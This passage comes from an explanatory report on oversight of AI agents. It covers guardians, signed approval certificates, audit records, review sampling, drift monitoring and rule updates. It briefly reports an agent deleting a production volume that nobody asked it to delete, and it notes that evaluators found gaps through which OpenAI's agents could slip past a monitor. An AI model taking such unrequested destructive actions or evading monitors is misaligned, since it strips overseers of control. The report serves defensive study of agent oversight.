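Once the approvals are complete, the system issues a signed certificate. It contains the contract, a digest of the evidence, the approvals, the policy version, an expiry time and the identity that may carry out the action. A separate program, the *broker*, holds the credentials and checks the certificate again immediately before acting. For example, it compares the firewall's current state with the evidence, in case someone has changed the firewall since the approval, and refuses to act if the two differ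 too much. Each certificate also carries a counter value. During an incident the system can raise the counter, which voids every unused certificate with a lower value. If the broker can't obtain the current value, it allows only less serious actions.

Every validator receives the same evidence, so one false report from a trusted source could mislead them all, which He and Yu list among the remaining risks. An auditor that approves grave actions should therefore look up at least one record itself, such as the cloud provider's own description of a storage volume.

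He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for data management. Three engineers labelled each one with the right decision, the right review path and whether the action was safe. Five runs through the set gave 2,500 admission attempts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Agreement with the engineers on the review path | 96.8% |
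| Median delay, policy rules only | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median delay, with three validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with asking a person every time | 68.2% |

If the 0.4% is a share of all attempts, the prototype wrongly admitted ten. Repeating a contract adds little new evidence, so those ten could be just two contracts, each admitted in all five runs. He and Yu don't report how many contracts were unsafe, so we can't calculate the miss rate, which is the share of attempts with unsafe contracts that the prototype admitted. If 50 of the 500 contracts were unsafe, the prototype had 250 chances to admit one, and ten errors would be a miss rate of 4%. The 3.2% of disagreements about the review path also matter more if the prototype sent serious actions to a lighter review than if it sent minor actions to a stricter one, and the results don't separate the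 two.

The prototype ran on one workstation, with simulated targets and replayed evidence, and the delays don't include time spent waiting for a person. The test shows that signing and checking certificates takes very little time, but it is much weaker evidence that the approvals are sound.

### What a usable record holds

An auditor reviewing a verdict a month later can judge it only from what the system saved. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules for when an agent may act. The contract lists what each event record must contain. The table fills in the main fields for the PocketOS deletion, as if a guardian had held it for review.

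| Field | Possible entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete this storage volume, with the exact call | Whether the action that ran was the one reviewed |
| State | Task concerns staging; volume holds production data | What the guardian knew |
| Rule version | Deletion rules, version 12 | Which rules applied that day |
| Component versions | Agent and guardian models and software | Whether an update changed the verdicts |
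| Verdict | Held for review | Whether the verdict was right |
| Reason | No person requested a deletion | Whether the guardian was right for a good reason |
| Reviewer | None assigned yet | Who is responsible for the decision |
| Review outcome | Pending | Whether the action may run |

The system should save these facts when it makes the decision. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, copies the policy and the action into the record at that moment and never reconstructs them later from the current policy file. Otherwise, an auditor might test an April decision against rules written in June. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for similar records, also records the identities of the user, the service account and the agent. At PocketOS, a record of these identities would have shown whose token the agent was using.

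With these fields, an auditor can rerun a rule engine on an old case and get the same verdict. A language-model guardian may give a different verdict when rerun, as Claude Code's classifier did when it judged the same 24 actions three times, so the auditor has to assess the saved verdict and reason instead of relying on a new run.

Storing the log beyond the agent's reach doesn't protect it from the people who run the system. ClinGuard, a framework for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, puts a digest of the previous entry into each new one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain after it. But *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with enough access could cut off the end of the log or replace the log along with the tool that verifies it. It therefore also requires the hospital to publish the latest digest regularly to an outside witness. Even an intact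 log can contain false entries if the computer that writes it can't be trusted, a limit that *CATP* also acknowledges for its signed receipts.

Zabolotnii treats a missing record as an operational failure rather than paperwork that can be completed later. Under CATP's rules, an action must not run if the system can't save a record of it. This prevents unrecorded actions, but it also means a full disk can stop the agent's work.

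### Pending reviews and cancelled approvals

In the Runtime Assurance Contract, a review is pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for changes, and only "approved" lets the action proceed. A record that marks an action for review and names a reviewer does not by itself give permission. An empty reviewer field means that nobody has taken the case yet. If no qualified reviewer can answer by the deadline, the system postpones the action or stops, because treating silence as consent would let more actions through unreviewed when reviewers are busy.

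An approval covers only the versions that the reviewer examined. It remains valid after the reviewer leaves, but it lapses if the rules, the component, the input, the proposed output or the surrounding facts change before the action runs, because nobody has judged the new combination.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when given, but it can't authorise the larger payment, so the paper's design cancels it. The approval stays cancelled even if another estimate brings the figure back to $4,800, because the case has changed twice since the decision.

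Bhadane and colleagues compared this rule with a system that never rechecks an approval, using 42 scripted cases. Of the 23 actions that should ultimately have been stopped, 15 took effect without rechecking and one took effect with it. That one was valid when it started, but the facts changed before it finished. Rechecking also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with five without rechecking. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the comparison system was designed without a way to detect later changes, so the result mainly illustrates how many extra reviews rechecking requires. They acknowledge that a simple check of the current amount before payment would catch many of the same errors.

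Cancelling an approval after every change would create needless work. In five further cases, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. A version that treated any change as relevant cancelled all five approvals, while a version that tracked only the facts behind each decision cancelled none. The narrower rule is safe only if the list of relevant facts is complete, because a change to a missing fact would leave an outdated approval in force.

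### Checking what the guardian received and decided

In the later audit, the auditor first looks for consequential actions that have no verdict. The guardian's own log doesn't include them, because it contains only what reached the guardian. The auditor needs a list from the system where the actions took effect, such as the cloud provider's log of deletions, and has to match each entry to a verdict. If PocketOS had used a guardian that reviewed only the agent's approved tools, Railway's log would have contained a deletion with no matching verdict.

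Large companies have such gaps too. According to *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI's agents could slip past its monitor* (Constantin, 2026), the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps in its coverage. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

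The next step is to judge a sample of the verdicts. Refusals are usually few enough to read in full, but approvals have to be sampled, and it makes sense to sample the serious ones more heavily. Suppose a guardian approved 200 serious actions and 9,800 routine ones in a month. The auditor examines all 200 serious approvals and finds four mistakes, then examines 490 routine ones, or one in 20, and finds one mistake. That mistake represents about 20 among all the routine approvals, so the estimate is 24 wrong approvals in 10,000, or 0.24%. Dividing the five mistakes found by the 690 approvals examined would give 0.7%, about three times as high. The estimate is rough, because finding one mistake in 490 is consistent with anywhere from one to about 110 mistakes among the routine approvals.

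The people who judge the sample should not have written the guardian's rules. ClinGuard's procedure assigns this job to clinicians who did not design the process under review, and it records their disagreements as evidence that a rule is unclear. For each wrong approval, the auditor should also check whether the guardian had the facts it needed. The model or the rule needs work if the guardian had those facts, but even a better model may make the same mistake without them.

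### Measures to watch

Sampling takes time, so an operator also needs figures that a computer can update daily. Each figure can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

| Measure | If it rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential actions reviewed | The guardian now covers more routes | A new tool or allow-rule may bypass it |
| Share of reviewed actions refused | The agent is behaving worse, or the guardian is stricter | The agent has improved, or the guardian is more lenient |
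| Share of refusals that people override | The guardian blocks too much, or people approve carelessly | Refusals are more accurate, or people have stopped questioning them |
| Time to reach a verdict | The guardian or its human reviewers are overloaded | The guardian may be skipping a step |
| Share of sampled approvals found wrong | The guardian misses more, or the agent proposes more dangerous actions | Either has improved, or the sample is too easy |

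A refusal rate alone doesn't show how many refusals were right. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 25 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if the errors were independent. Gusto could therefore see the same figure even if none of the actions were dangerous. It would have to read a sample of the refusals to find out how many were right.

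A guardian that approves everything may be watching a very good agent, or it may have stopped working. Wu and colleagues therefore compare ClinGuard's verdicts with the usual pattern in the same hospital unit. They track the *entropy* of the verdicts:

H = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of each of the four verdicts: approve, revise, veto and escalate. H is zero when every verdict is the same and grows as the verdicts become more evenly mixed. A low value is normal for an agent that has learned local procedures well, so the alarm goes off when H moves far from the unit's baseline in either direction. It also goes off when approvals reach 100% without a recent rule change.

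ClinGuard's design uses a *cumulative sum* to distinguish a lasting change from one bad day. In a simplified example, the guardian in one unit usually refuses 1% of actions. Each day the monitor takes that day's refusal rate, subtracts 1.2 percentage points, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1.5 points. A single day at 2% adds 0.8 points, which four days at the usual 1% cancel. A steady rate of 1.5% adds 0.3 points a day and triggers the alarm on the fifth day.

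Operators should measure delay separately for automated and human review. In ClinGuard's load tests, the automated checks and record-keeping took a median of about 0.1 seconds, less than 1% of each transaction's time, and the agent's own model took most of the rest. A nurse who has to sign a request may take an hour, and an average over both kinds of review would hide that delay.

### Anthropic's regraded sessions

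Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval using real work sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second scale helps distinguish the agent's mistakes from actions the user requested, such as deleting a production table.

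Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a production database is an example of severity 7. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Neither percentage is the rate of serious harm in ordinary use. The pipeline chose sessions because something in them looked suspicious, so harm is probably more common in them than in other sessions. It may also have missed harmful sessions, and nobody graded the ones it didn't flag.

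The comparison between the two modes has a similar problem. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, serious harm rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have a lower rate among flagged sessions but more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

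Users also choose their mode, and they may switch to manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The grader may also miss the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier, in which case it would undercount the harm that the classifier let through. The result still agrees with the tester study, where people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. To estimate the overall rate, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode, including ones the pipeline had not flagged.

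### Drift

A guardian's results can worsen even if nobody changes it. The consensus from an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 lists runtime assurance among ten principles for managing AI agents, and uses the term more broadly than aviation engineers do. Under this principle, an agent's stored memory and actions must keep meeting the requirements that testers checked before release, even as its inputs and surroundings change. An agent that remembers things between sessions can drift without any software update. For example, it may have noted in May that a storage volume held only test data, and still rely on that note in July, when it may no longer be true.

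The recommended safeguards include checking new information before it enters long-term memory, saving earlier versions of the memory so operators can restore them, and monitoring the agent independently instead of relying on its own reports. The same reasoning applies to the guardian, because its description of the company's trusted systems can go out of date and a new agent may make mistakes that the guardian's rules don't anticipate.

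### Updating the guardian without weakening it

The guardian therefore has to change sometimes, but each change could let through actions that the old version blocked. ClinGuard keeps its reviewer fixed while the agent it reviews learns or gets replaced. People write the reviewer's rules, and neither the agent nor feedback from other AI systems can adjust them. This is meant to keep the reviewer from gradually becoming more lenient and the agent's training from shaping the checks the agent has to pass.

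When the hospital wants to change a rule, the procedure is as follows:

1. The new rule has to pass three sets of cases: some it must catch, some it must allow, and some where the information is insufficient and it must not decide.
2. The new version judges a stored collection of past transactions. Someone reviews every case that it newly blocks, and a named person has to approve every case that it newly allows.
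3. The new version runs in *shadow mode*, where it records verdicts on live work but carries out no actions.
4. Clinicians judge a sample of those verdicts, with extra cases near the threshold between approval and refusal. Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred transactions for each process and unit as a working minimum.
5. After a further review, the system can begin to act, with a person approving each action.

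The second step matters because an overall improvement can hide new mistakes. For example, the strengthened version of auto mode missed a few of Apollo's held-out attacks that the old version had caught. A list of newly allowed cases would show a reviewer which protections had disappeared.

A new agent model also invalidates the old baseline, so the hospital has to measure normal behaviour again. ClinGuard is designed to automatically reduce what the agent may do on its own if near-misses or delays increase during use.

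Other designers want guardians to adapt faster. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), software agents generate new safety tools. Because such a tool can contain a vulnerability, one agent runs it in an isolated container and a separate auditing agent reviews the results before the tool enters the library. This process could respond to a new danger sooner than a committee of clinicians, but it depends on the auditing agent not making the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the tool.

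ClinGuard's slower procedure has not yet been used in live clinical work either. Its developers took 200 proposals based on synthetic patient records and altered each in five ways, adding a different fault each time. The reviewer detected the intended fault in 91.1% of the 1,000 altered versions. The developers derived the faults from the reviewer's checks, so this figure doesn't show how the reviewer would handle unexpected faults. In the load tests, the reviewer approved none of the 674 transactions the developers analysed, partly because the records lacked required forms. A planned trial at Duke Health would start in shadow mode, which would give the first evidence of how often the reviewer blocks sound proposals.
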